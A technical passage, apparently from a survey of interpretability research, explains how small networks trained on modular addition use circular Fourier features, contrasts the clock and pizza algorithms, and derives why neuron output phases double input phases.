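Researchers can also replace the activation with the fitted wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a language model on a sum such as a' + b, replaced the activation for a' with the value their fit gives for a, and measured how much the logit for a + b rose. They compared this with copying in the entire real activation for a, which shows how much effect a replacement at that point could have. Engels and colleagues also set everything outside the plane to its average, because other copies of the original day might otherwise shift the answer back toward it.

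Success could have dull explanations, and each control addresses one of them:

- A fit to the numbers in shuffled order shows whether the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.
- A fit to 80% of the numbers, tested on the other 20%, shows whether it has memorised individual values.
- A polynomial with the same number of terms shows whether any smooth curve would do.
- An equal number of principal components shows whether the waves matter more than the directions with the most variance.

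The waves beat the principal components for addition but did worse on three of five other numerical tasks.

Substitution tests whether the plane holds enough information. Setting s = 0 in the amplitude intervention removes the plane, which tests whether the network can perform the task without it. A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the network used the angle, since the plane may hold other information. If accuracy doesn't drop, the network may not have used the plane, or it may have a backup elsewhere.

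### Two networks with the same circle

Suppose two networks represent the hour n by the same pair, x = cos(30°n) and y = sin(30°n). The first computes the logit for each hour c as x cos(30°c) + y sin(30°c), so it outputs the correct hour. The second uses only x cos(30°c), so it outputs twelve when x is positive and six when x is negative. When the input is two o'clock, the first outputs two and the second outputs twelve. The two networks have the same activations, so the plots, Fourier peaks and fits of those activations are also the same.

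| Change to the pair | Network that reads x and y | Network that reads only x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 |
| Substitute the fitted point for five o'clock | 5 | 6, as at a real five o'clock |
| Double the amplitude | 2, logits doubled | 12, logits doubled |
| Remove the plane | All hours tie | All hours tie |
| Rotate by 60° | 4 | 6 |
| Reverse the sign of y | 10 | 12, logits unchanged |

Substitution, doubling and removal don't distinguish the two networks, because both respond as a polar reading predicts. The rotation does, because it moves the second network's answer by six hours instead of two. If the starting hour were twelve o'clock, the same rotation wouldn't change that answer at all. But if the task were only to say whether the hour is nearer to twelve or to six, x alone would be enough, and the second network would pass the rotation test too.

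Changing y alone is the most direct test of whether the network uses the two numbers as one unit. In a real network, the direction that has no effect on the output could lie anywhere in the plane, so the researcher has to move the pair in several directions. Statistics on the activations can't replace this test. Engels and colleagues count a two-number feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They acknowledge that this definition is purely statistical, and the circle here meets it in both networks.

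### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Even when an intervention changes the output as predicted, it may do so through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 on input A and −1 on input B but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 on both inputs but would change the output if it were nonzero. A researcher who searches for a direction with a large effect may choose the diagonal between them. Replacing B's component along the diagonal with A's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This changes the output, although the network doesn't use the first entry and the second doesn't normally vary.

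Finding the plane from the activations alone guards against the problem in this example, because the vectors u and v from the Fourier procedure have no component along an entry that is always 0.

It also helps to compare a part's effect with that of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In a small language model judging film reviews, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the entire activation did. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding a larger one. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence for a polar reading. The same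 caution applies to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which steered answers by setting the phases of number features to new values but also multiplied the amplitudes by ten.

Rotation has a related weakness. It keeps the pair on its circle but leaves the rest of the activation as the old input produced it, and perhaps no real input produces that combination. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that such departures from natural activations can be harmless or can trigger normally dormant behaviour, but they had no general method for telling which. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) shows that the intended answer may therefore come from a mechanism the model never otherwise uses.

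A polar reading may also fit only because the researcher had so much freedom in choosing the description. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any model to any algorithm. Their maps reached over 80% accuracy on intervention tests in untrained networks. The polar conversion is nonlinear but fixed, so a researcher who fits only a plane and a few frequencies has much less freedom. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the result that freedom can produce.

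## How do networks combine two phases into the phase of a sum?

To add two numbers on a circle, a network has to turn the angles ωa and ωb into the angle ω(a + b). Researchers have proposed two ways trained networks do this. The clock algorithm multiplies the points on the circle at angles ωa and ωb, and the pizza algorithm adds them. Both can give the right answer, but they should produce different amplitudes, and most attempts to tell them apart rely on that difference.

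### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues proposed the clock algorithm for their one-layer transformer with p = 113. In polar form it is a single multiplication:

e^{iωa} · e^{iωb} = e^{iω(a + b)}

On a 12-hour clock with ω = 30°, five is at 150° and nine is at 270°. Multiplying these two points as complex numbers adds their angles to give 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. Every point on the clock has amplitude 1, so the product of any two also has amplitude 1.

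A network has to do this with real numbers, in three steps:

1. The embedding looks up cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
2. The attention and MLP layers form the four products of these numbers and combine them into cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the network takes a weighted sum of these two values that equals cos(ω(a + b − c)).

When p is prime, this score is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer. The network repeats the three steps at several frequencies and adds the scores.

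### The evidence for the clock

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding had noticeable power at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The same five dominate the matrix that turns neuron outputs into logits. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine over c at each of the five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size.

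Each pattern multiplies a particular weighted sum of the 512 neuron outputs. If the network follows the clock algorithm, this weighted sum should be a multiple of cos(ω(a + b)) or sin(ω(a + b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues found that its two largest terms were

44.6 cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − 43.6 sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

The two coefficients differ in size by only about 2%, and in an exact cos(ω(a + b)) they would be the same size. This matters because the product of the cosines alone would be an equal mix of waves in a + b and a − b. The single wave 44.1 cos(ω(a + b)) explains 93.2% of the variance of this weighted sum. For the other nine, a single wave explains between 93.5% and 98.2%.

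The logits also fit the algorithm. The formula Σ α_k cos(ω_k(a + b − c)), with one fitted coefficient α_k for each of the five frequencies, explains 95% of the variance of about 1.4 million logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real logits with the fitted ones, the test loss, a measure of error, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

They then removed parts of the network's computation:

| Change | Test loss |
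|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron outputs | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73, so the network without the ten directions did worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and removal had the same effect on them.

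None of these changes rotates a pair. But the step from neuron outputs to logits is only a weighted sum with known weights, so the fitted formula predicts how a rotation would change the answer. There is therefore strong evidence that the polar reading is faithful for this last part of the network.

### Where the multiplication happens

Step 2 is less clear. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with a polynomial in the cosines and sines of one frequency, including products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance, and replacing those neurons' outputs with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. The fits show that the neuron outputs contain the products, but not how a neuron makes a product when it only adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU.

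Attention can do some of the multiplying. The attention layer has four heads, units that each decide separately how much to copy from each position. A head gives a the weight A, which is close to ½ + γ(cos(ωa + θ) − cos(ωb + θ)) for constants γ and θ, and gives b the weight 1 − A. This formula explains 98% to 99% of the variance of the weights. If θ = 0 and the head copies a cosine from each position, its output is

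A cos(ωa) + (1 − A) cos(ωb) = ½(cos(ωa) + cos(ωb)) + γ(cos(ωa) − cos(ωb))²

Expanding the square gives the term −2γ cos(ωa) cos(ωb), which is one of the products the clock needs.

Only two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two used frequency 42 with opposite signs, so their products cancelled and they mainly made the original waves larger. The MLP layer must therefore produce most of the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar split in a model that draws the answer as an image, where waves in a single input appear at the attention layer and the products appear in the feed-forward (MLP) layer.

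### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers with p = 59. In some of them they fixed the attention so that it gave both inputs the same weight. Such a network can't multiply through attention, and its MLP layer in effect receives the sum of the two points:

e^{iωa} + e^{iωb} = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · e^{iω(a + b)/2}

This follows from factoring e^{iω(a + b)/2} out of both terms on the left. The remaining factor is e^{iω(a − b)/2} + e^{−iω(a − b)/2}, whose imaginary parts cancel.

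The phase is now half of ω(a + b), so the network has to double it. The amplitude depends on the difference between the inputs. For five plus nine, the sum of the points has amplitude 1 and angle 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock again. Zhong and colleagues use the average of the points instead of the sum, which halves the amplitude but doesn't change the angle.

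| Inputs | Angle of the product | Amplitude of the sum | Angle of the sum | Doubled angle | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 9 | 60° | 1.00 | 210° | 60° | 2 |
| 7 and 7 | 60° | 2.00 | 210° | 60° | 2 |
| 1 and 11 | 0° | 1.73 | 0° | 0° | 12 |
| 5 and 10 | 90° | 0.52 | 225° | 90° | 3 |
| 3 and 9 | 0° | 0 | none | none | 12 |
| 4 and 10 | 60° | 0 | none | none | 2 |

For one and eleven, half the sum is 180°, but the cosine in front is negative and moves the point to the opposite side, at 0°. Doubling the angle removes this difference because 180° becomes a full turn. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The areas around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices, hence the name.

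Three and nine are opposite each other on the clock, so their points add up to zero, which has no phase. The same is true of four and ten, although the right answer to the addition is different. A network that has only the sum of the points on this circle can't distinguish the two cases.

Squaring would double the angle exactly:

(e^{iωa} + e^{iωb})² = 4 cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · e^{iω(a + b)}

Multiplying out the left side gives e^{2iωa} + e^{2iωb} + 2e^{iω(a + b)}, so the square contains the clock's product. The two algorithms are more closely related than their names suggest. Networks with ReLU neurons double the angle approximately, by combining absolute values, and Zhong and colleagues give the resulting logits as

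|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The clock's logits lack the factor in front, which is the pizza's input-dependent amplitude.

### Why several frequencies help

When p is odd, two inputs are never exactly opposite. They would have to be an odd number of half turns apart, so 2k(a − b) would be an odd multiple of p and therefore odd. But 2k(a − b) is even.

With p = 59, the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| can still get close to zero, with a minimum of 0.027. One network of Zhong and colleagues used circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. When the inputs are 26 apart, the factor is 0.027 at frequency 17, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so those two circles can still supply the answer.

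Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embedding to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%.

They also found a second, weaker remedy in the embedding. For each main circle with step ω, the network had an accompanying circle with step 2ω, where opposite points of the main circle coincide. Adding the points for a and b on the accompanying circle gives 2 cos(ω(a − b)) · e^{iω(a + b)}, which has the right phase without doubling, apart from a sign that the readout can correct. The accompanying circles form early in training but matter little by the end. On their own they gave an accuracy of 16.7%.

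The clock works for opposite inputs, but it too needs several frequencies to separate the right answer from its neighbours on each circle. With p = 113 and only frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the wrong answer about 1.4.

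McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their bound implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead over every other answer of more than a tenth of its own score. They found about the same logarithmic growth in trained clock and pizza networks.

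### Telling the two algorithms apart

For the right answer, c = a + b, so the wave cos(ω(a + b − c)) equals 1. This leaves only the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| in the pizza's logit, so the correct logit should change with the difference between the inputs, whereas in the clock it should be constant.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called distance irrelevance. They take the standard deviation of the correct logits among input pairs with the same difference, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A pure pizza network with one frequency scores 0, because the difference fully determines the correct logit.

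Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, changing either has the same effect and the score is 100%. In the clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the score is lower.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
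|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with constant attention uses the pizza and the one with ordinary attention uses the clock. The evidence for the pizza is more direct. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance of the logits on a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. For the ordinary-attention network, a high distance irrelevance mainly serves to rule out the pizza, because in an ideal clock the correct logits don't vary and the measure would be 0 divided by 0. The correct logits on a single circle in that network unexpectedly depended on a + b, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to an imperfect readout.

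Logits from a pizza network can also fit the clock formula well. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial pizza logits and found that the clock's waves explained 81% of their variance. This is because |cos x| has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of ½. The clock formula captures only the mean, so its share is (2/π)² divided by ½, which is 8/π², or about 0.81. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is well above this limit, so their logits did not come from a pure pizza network.

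Sager and colleagues propose adding the pizza's waves to the fit and measuring how much the fit improves. For artificial pizza logits, the explained variance rose by 0.19. In their own networks, which add modulo 31, it rose by at most 0.0012, and distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. These networks have no attention layer, so a correct logit that does not depend on the difference between the inputs is not evidence that attention performed the multiplication.

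Attention influences which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers whose attention ranged from constant to ordinary, and found that the learned algorithm shifted from pizza to clock as the attention became more ordinary. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to switch. One network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 still scored as a pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. Another network showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that faded as the network became a clock.

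These comparisons leave out many networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy met their criterion for circular embeddings, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, which neither algorithm describes.

### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken and colleagues, and later Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one solution. They start from the preactivation of a single neuron in the first MLP layer, which they write, apart from scale, as

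cos(ωa + φ_a) + cos(ωb + φ_b)

The neuron has two input phases, one for each number. If they are equal, with φ_a = φ_b = φ, the preactivation becomes

2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

and the neuron depends only on the pizza's sum of two points. All such neurons at one frequency together contain just two numbers, the coordinates of a point in a disc. If the two phases vary independently from neuron to neuron, the neurons together contain four numbers, the coordinates of both original points. These trace a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Swaroop proved that idealised networks with independent phases also reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows, so equal phases are not necessary for the task.

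The preactivation doesn't contain a product of a wave in a and a wave in b in either case. If the formula is right, the clock's point e^{iω(a + b)} doesn't exist before the ReLU.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network, they applied principal component analysis to the preactivations of the neurons of one frequency. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance in both networks, and both plots showed a disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus.

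They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded the input pair at which each neuron was most active. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a and b are at the same point of its circle. In networks with either constant or ordinary attention, most peaks lay near a = b. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the peak distributions of these two kinds of network differed by 0.02 to 0.03, and each differed from that of the side-by-side networks by 0.17 to 0.21.

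Nanda and colleagues fitted neurons' outputs after the ReLU with polynomials that contain products, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the preactivations before it. Both fits can be correct for the same neuron, though they seem to contradict each other, because a ReLU can turn a sum of two waves into something that contains their product.

McCracken and colleagues also describe a more abstract algorithm that covers both cases. When p has a suitable factor, some inputs share exactly the same point on a circle. With p = 66 and frequency 11, these are the numbers that differ by a multiple of six, and mathematicians call such a set a coset. A prime p has no such repeats, but it has near repeats. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring points on the circle:

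{c − m₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + m₂d}

For a prime p and frequency k, adding d to a number moves it to the next point on the circle, so kd leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. When k = 14 and p = 113, d is 105, which is equivalent to −8. The nearest neighbours of c are c − 8 and c + 8, and the next nearest are c − 16 and c + 16. At frequency 35, the nearest neighbours are c − 42 and c + 42. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different run of candidates, and adding the logits across frequencies gives the highest total to the candidate near the middle of every run.

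The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Supporting this view, McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with p = 66 preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. But the description applies to any network that combines a few suitable waves, whether it multiplies points or adds them. It explains how the frequencies work together, but not how the network combines two phases into one.

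Some differences between the networks also remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, and found that neither always separates transformers with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. Gradient symmetricity still separated them fairly well. The difference between the distributions was 0.78 on that measure and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Both kinds of transformer differed strongly on both measures from a network that simply adds the embeddings. With ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons contain a wave in a + b before the ReLU, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinear step.

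Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both kinds of transformer contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in later layers and in the logits. On this evidence, the input to the first MLP layer in both kinds is well described as mostly the sum of two points. The networks differ in how much multiplication attention has done before that layer, and in how strongly the amplitude of the result still depends on a − b.

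## Why is a neuron's output phase twice its input phase?

The clock and the pizza both depend on neurons that turn a sum of two waves into one wave in the sum of the inputs. In trained networks, most of these neurons follow a simple rule. He and colleagues call the inputs x and y and the answer j. If a neuron's input weights are α cos(ωn + φ) and its output weights are β cos(ωj + ψ), then after training

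ψ ≈ 2φ

up to full turns. This relation is the doubled phase. For example, a neuron with an input phase of 50° has an output phase of about 100°.

He et al. trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on all 529 input pairs for p = 23. When they plotted 2φ against ψ, every neuron lay on the diagonal. Yip et al. found the same relation in a transformer with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 neurons. For neurons with frequency 12, the line ψ = 2φ explained more than 99% of the variance (R² > 0.99).

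Yip and colleagues then repeated the training from 150 other random starts. A neuron's phases can be compared only if its input and output weights have the same strongest frequency, which was true of every neuron in 100 of the 151 networks. In 78 of these 100, R² was above 0.9 at every important frequency. A neuron's weights also contain weak waves at other frequencies, whose phases don't generally follow the rule. The rule is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of the Fourier transform, which treats all frequencies alike.

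### What one squaring neuron computes

These networks use the ReLU, but the algebra is simpler for a neuron that squares its preactivation. The substitution is reasonable because when He and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring after training, their network still had 100% accuracy.

The neuron adds its input weights for x and y, squares the result and multiplies it by the output weight for j:

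(α cos(ωx + φ) + α cos(ωy + φ))² · β cos(ωj + ψ)

As in the pizza, the sum in the brackets equals 2α cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ). Since 2 cos² u = 1 + cos 2u, its square is

2α² cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)]

This is where the factor of two comes from, because squaring doubles the whole angle, including the input phase. Multiplying by the output weight and splitting the product of cosines gives

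α²β cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · [cos(ω(x + y − j) + 2φ − ψ) + 2 cos(ωj + ψ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 2φ + ψ)]

The cosine that contains x + y − j is the signal. If ψ = 2φ, it becomes cos(ω(x + y − j)), which is largest at the right answer and does not depend on φ, so all neurons with this frequency contribute the same signal. The two unwanted terms become 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) and cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ), which still vary from neuron to neuron.

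The rule also has a more direct explanation. For a given difference between x and y, the neuron is most active when ω(x + y) = −2φ. Its output weight for answer j is largest when ωj = −ψ. Setting ψ = 2φ makes these angles equal, so the neuron adds most to the answer for which it is most active.

Other output phases would cause errors. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment. If every neuron had the same D, the peak of the signal would move by D/ω steps. If D varied randomly around the circle, the neurons' signals would cancel along with the unwanted terms.

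### How several neurons cancel the unwanted terms

A single neuron can't add, because its output weights are a fixed list and the inputs only change the number that multiplies the whole list. Working together, several neurons with different phases can add.

Take three neurons on the 12-hour clock, with ω = 30°, α = β = 1 and input phases of 0°, 120° and 240°. Their output phases are 0°, 240° and 120° (480° less a full turn), so their output weights peak at twelve, four and eight o'clock. For five plus nine, they contribute the following amounts, leaving out the shared factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2), which is 0.25:

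| Answer | Neuron with φ = 0° | Neuron with φ = 120° | Neuron with φ = 240° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −3 |

The sum of the three signals peaks at two o'clock, although no single neuron's output weights peak there. The values of 2φ are 0°, 240° and 120°, and the values of 4φ are 0°, 120° and 240°. Three cosines of equal amplitude spaced 120° apart add up to zero, so both unwanted terms disappear and the signals add up to 3 cos(ω(x + y − j)).

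For any number of neurons with the same frequency, the unwanted terms cancel if

Σ e^{2iφ} = 0 and Σ e^{4iφ} = 0

Evenly spaced phases usually meet these conditions, but four neurons at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° do not. For each of them, 4φ is a whole number of turns, so the terms with 4φ add up instead of cancelling. Five or more evenly spaced neurons always meet both conditions.

Trained networks come close to this phase symmetry. Within one frequency, He and colleagues found that the averages of the cosine and sine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ were all near zero. Yip and colleagues measured the gaps between neighbouring phases at frequency 12. The gaps averaged 0.054 radians, or about 3.1°, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Perfectly even spacing would give a standard deviation of zero, while independent random phases would give one about equal to the average gap. The phases are therefore closer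 to randomly spaced than evenly spaced, and the cancellation is only approximate. Yip and colleagues count phases as roughly uniform if the average gap exceeds the standard deviation, a lenient criterion that random phases come close to meeting. Of their 100 networks, 54 met it.

He et al. also built networks by formula, each with 128 neurons whose phases φ filled only part of the circle. The table compares each network's loss with R, the length of the average of the points e^{2iφ}. For phases spread evenly over a range of L radians, R = |sin L|/L.

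| Range of input phases | R for the doubled phases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 72° | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 0° to 144° | 0.23 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0° to 216° | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0° to 288° | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0° to 360° | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With the narrowest range, the network did worse than guessing, which would give a loss of about 3.14. It also did worse with the range up to 288° than with the range up to 216°, because the unwanted terms contain 2φ and 4φ rather than φ, and judging by R, the doubled phases cancel slightly better over the smaller range. By the same formula, half a circle would be as good as a full one for squaring neurons.

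### The false peaks that remain

Even perfect phase symmetry leaves the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2), because it doesn't contain φ. Multiplied by the signal, it gives three waves:

½ cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(ω(2y − j))

The network adds these up over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. For any whole number z, the sum of cos(2πkz/p) over these frequencies is (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, and −½ otherwise. Each of the three waves therefore turns into a spike at a single answer. With N neurons for each frequency and a shared amplitude factor a, Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues gives the logit for answer j as

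(aN/2) · [−1 + (p/2) · 1(j = x + y) + (p/4) · 1(j = 2x) + (p/4) · 1(j = 2y)]

where 1(…) is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise.

In a worked example by He and colleagues, p = 23 and the inputs are 3 and 7. In units of aN/2, the right answer, 10, has a logit of 10.5. The answers 6 and 14, twice the inputs, have false peaks of 4.75, and every other answer has a logit of −1. If the inputs are equal, the three peaks coincide and the right answer has a logit of 22. The right answer always has the largest logit, and its lead grows with a, so larger weights raise its predicted probability. The total error in the predicted probabilities is at most p · e^{−aNp/8}.

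He and colleagues define a as αβ² in the proposition, but the expansion above gives α²β, because the neuron squares its input weights, not its output weights. The difference hardly matters here, because the proposition requires a to be the same for all neurons, and both amplitudes varied little across neurons in the trained network.

The proposition also idealises the network in other ways. It assumes that every frequency has the same number of neurons, which is impossible with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies. Yip and colleagues' main network departs much further from this assumption, since it uses only four of 29 possible frequencies. With so few, the three waves don't become clean spikes, although neurons at the same frequency can still cancel each other's unwanted terms.

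### A property of the network or of the labels?

Relabelling the inputs shifts a neuron's phases but not its misalignment. If every input label goes up by n₀, the output labels must go up by 2n₀ for the task to remain addition, so the two shifts cancel:

2(φ − ωn₀) − (ψ − 2ωn₀) = 2φ − ψ

The choice of zero therefore can't create or remove the doubled phase, as long as the labels still describe addition. But an indexing error can hide it. Shifting both lists by one position changes 2φ − ψ by ω in every neuron. With p = 23 and k = 1, this error is 15.7°, which is easy to mistake for imperfect alignment.

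The rule can also be written without phases. If a neuron's input weights contain c times a cosine and s times a sine, its output weights must contain the cosine and sine in the proportion c² − s² to 2cs. For c = 3 and s = 4, that is −7 to 24. In polar form, the phase doubles from −53.1° to −106.3°. Polar form also makes it obvious why neurons with different phases contribute the same signal.

The doubled phase is good evidence that amplitude and phase describe these small networks faithfully. The phases come from weights that the network multiplies by on every input, so the network certainly uses them. The fitted cosines may still leave out something important.

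To test the polar reading, we could rotate each neuron's input phase by its own random angle and its output phase by twice that angle. If the reading is right, the network should still answer correctly as long as the new phases are well spread, but it should fail if we rotate only the input phases. Moving all the phases together would be a poor test, because shifting every input weight by m positions only relabels the inputs, which changes the network's answer by 2m whatever its weights are.

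### Why the factor is two

Many networks have separate input weights for x and y, so each neuron has two input phases, φ₁ and φ₂. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out a full set of weights for such a network by hand. Every list of weights is a cosine, φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and the output phase φ₃ satisfies

φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

When both inputs share their weights, φ₁ = φ₂ and the condition becomes the doubled phase.

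With squaring, each neuron adds nine waves to the logits. The condition removes the phase from the wave in x + y − j, so that wave adds up across neurons. The other eight keep random phases and almost cancel if there are enough neurons. Two of these are the waves in 2x − j and 2y − j, with phases φ₁ − φ₂ and φ₂ − φ₁. In a network with shared weights, however, both differences are zero, so these two waves also add up and produce the false peaks.

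Gromov also compared the formula with trained networks, in which φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered sharply around zero. The clustering was tighter with the AdamW optimiser than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks reached full accuracy with fewer neurons than the hand-built ones, because training can adjust individual phases to cancel better than random ones do. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports the same relation in networks trained on a generalised form of modular addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random input phases and φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ give the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

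The condition φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ is also necessary for a network with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons to have the largest possible margin for a fixed overall weight size. The margin is the gap between the right logit and the highest wrong one, on the input where this gap is smallest. A network with the largest possible margin must also use every frequency. Both requirements come from a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates.

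*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to sums of more than two numbers. To add K numbers, its neurons raise the preactivation to the power K, and in the networks with the largest margin, the output phase is the sum of all K input phases. The factor of two therefore comes from the number of inputs, and a network that added three numbers with shared weights would have ψ = 3φ.

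These theorems describe the best networks but don't prove that training produces them. In an experiment with four inputs, p = 47 and 2,944 neurons, Li and colleagues did find that each neuron's weights settled on a single frequency, and that the neurons covered all frequencies about equally.

### How training aligns the phases

Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. He et al. analyse the early part of training, when the weights are so small that the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Lowering the loss then amounts to raising the correct logit relative to the average logit, summed over all input pairs.

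This total has a simple form for one squaring neuron with one frequency. The average logit is zero, because the output weights add up to zero. At j = x + y, the signal is cos D, where D = 2φ − ψ. The unwanted terms average to zero over all p² pairs, and the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) averages ½. The total is therefore

(p²/2) · α²β cos D

Training pushes the weights in the direction in which this total rises fastest. If t measures training time, this gives

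dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dφ/dt = −2pβ sin D

dψ/dt = p(α²/β) sin D

For the amplitudes, these rates are the slopes of the total multiplied by 2/p, because a list of p weights with amplitude α has a squared length of pα²/2. For the phases, the slopes are also divided by α² or β². Shifting a wave's phase by one degree changes its weights more when the wave is large, so the same slope shifts a large wave's phase less.

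Combining the last two equations gives the rate at which the misalignment changes:

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

He et al. use the same plus sign in a summary table but a minus sign in two equations in the main text. The plus sign is correct because 2φ and ψ move toward each other, so their speeds add.

Under these equations, ψ approaches 2φ because D moves toward 0° from either side. D falls when it is between 0° and 180°, where sin D is positive, and rises when it is between −180° and 0°. At exactly 180° D does not change, but any small disturbance moves it away. If D starts more than 90° from 0° in either direction, cos D is negative, so the amplitudes shrink at first and grow only after the phases have turned enough to bring D within 90° of 0°.

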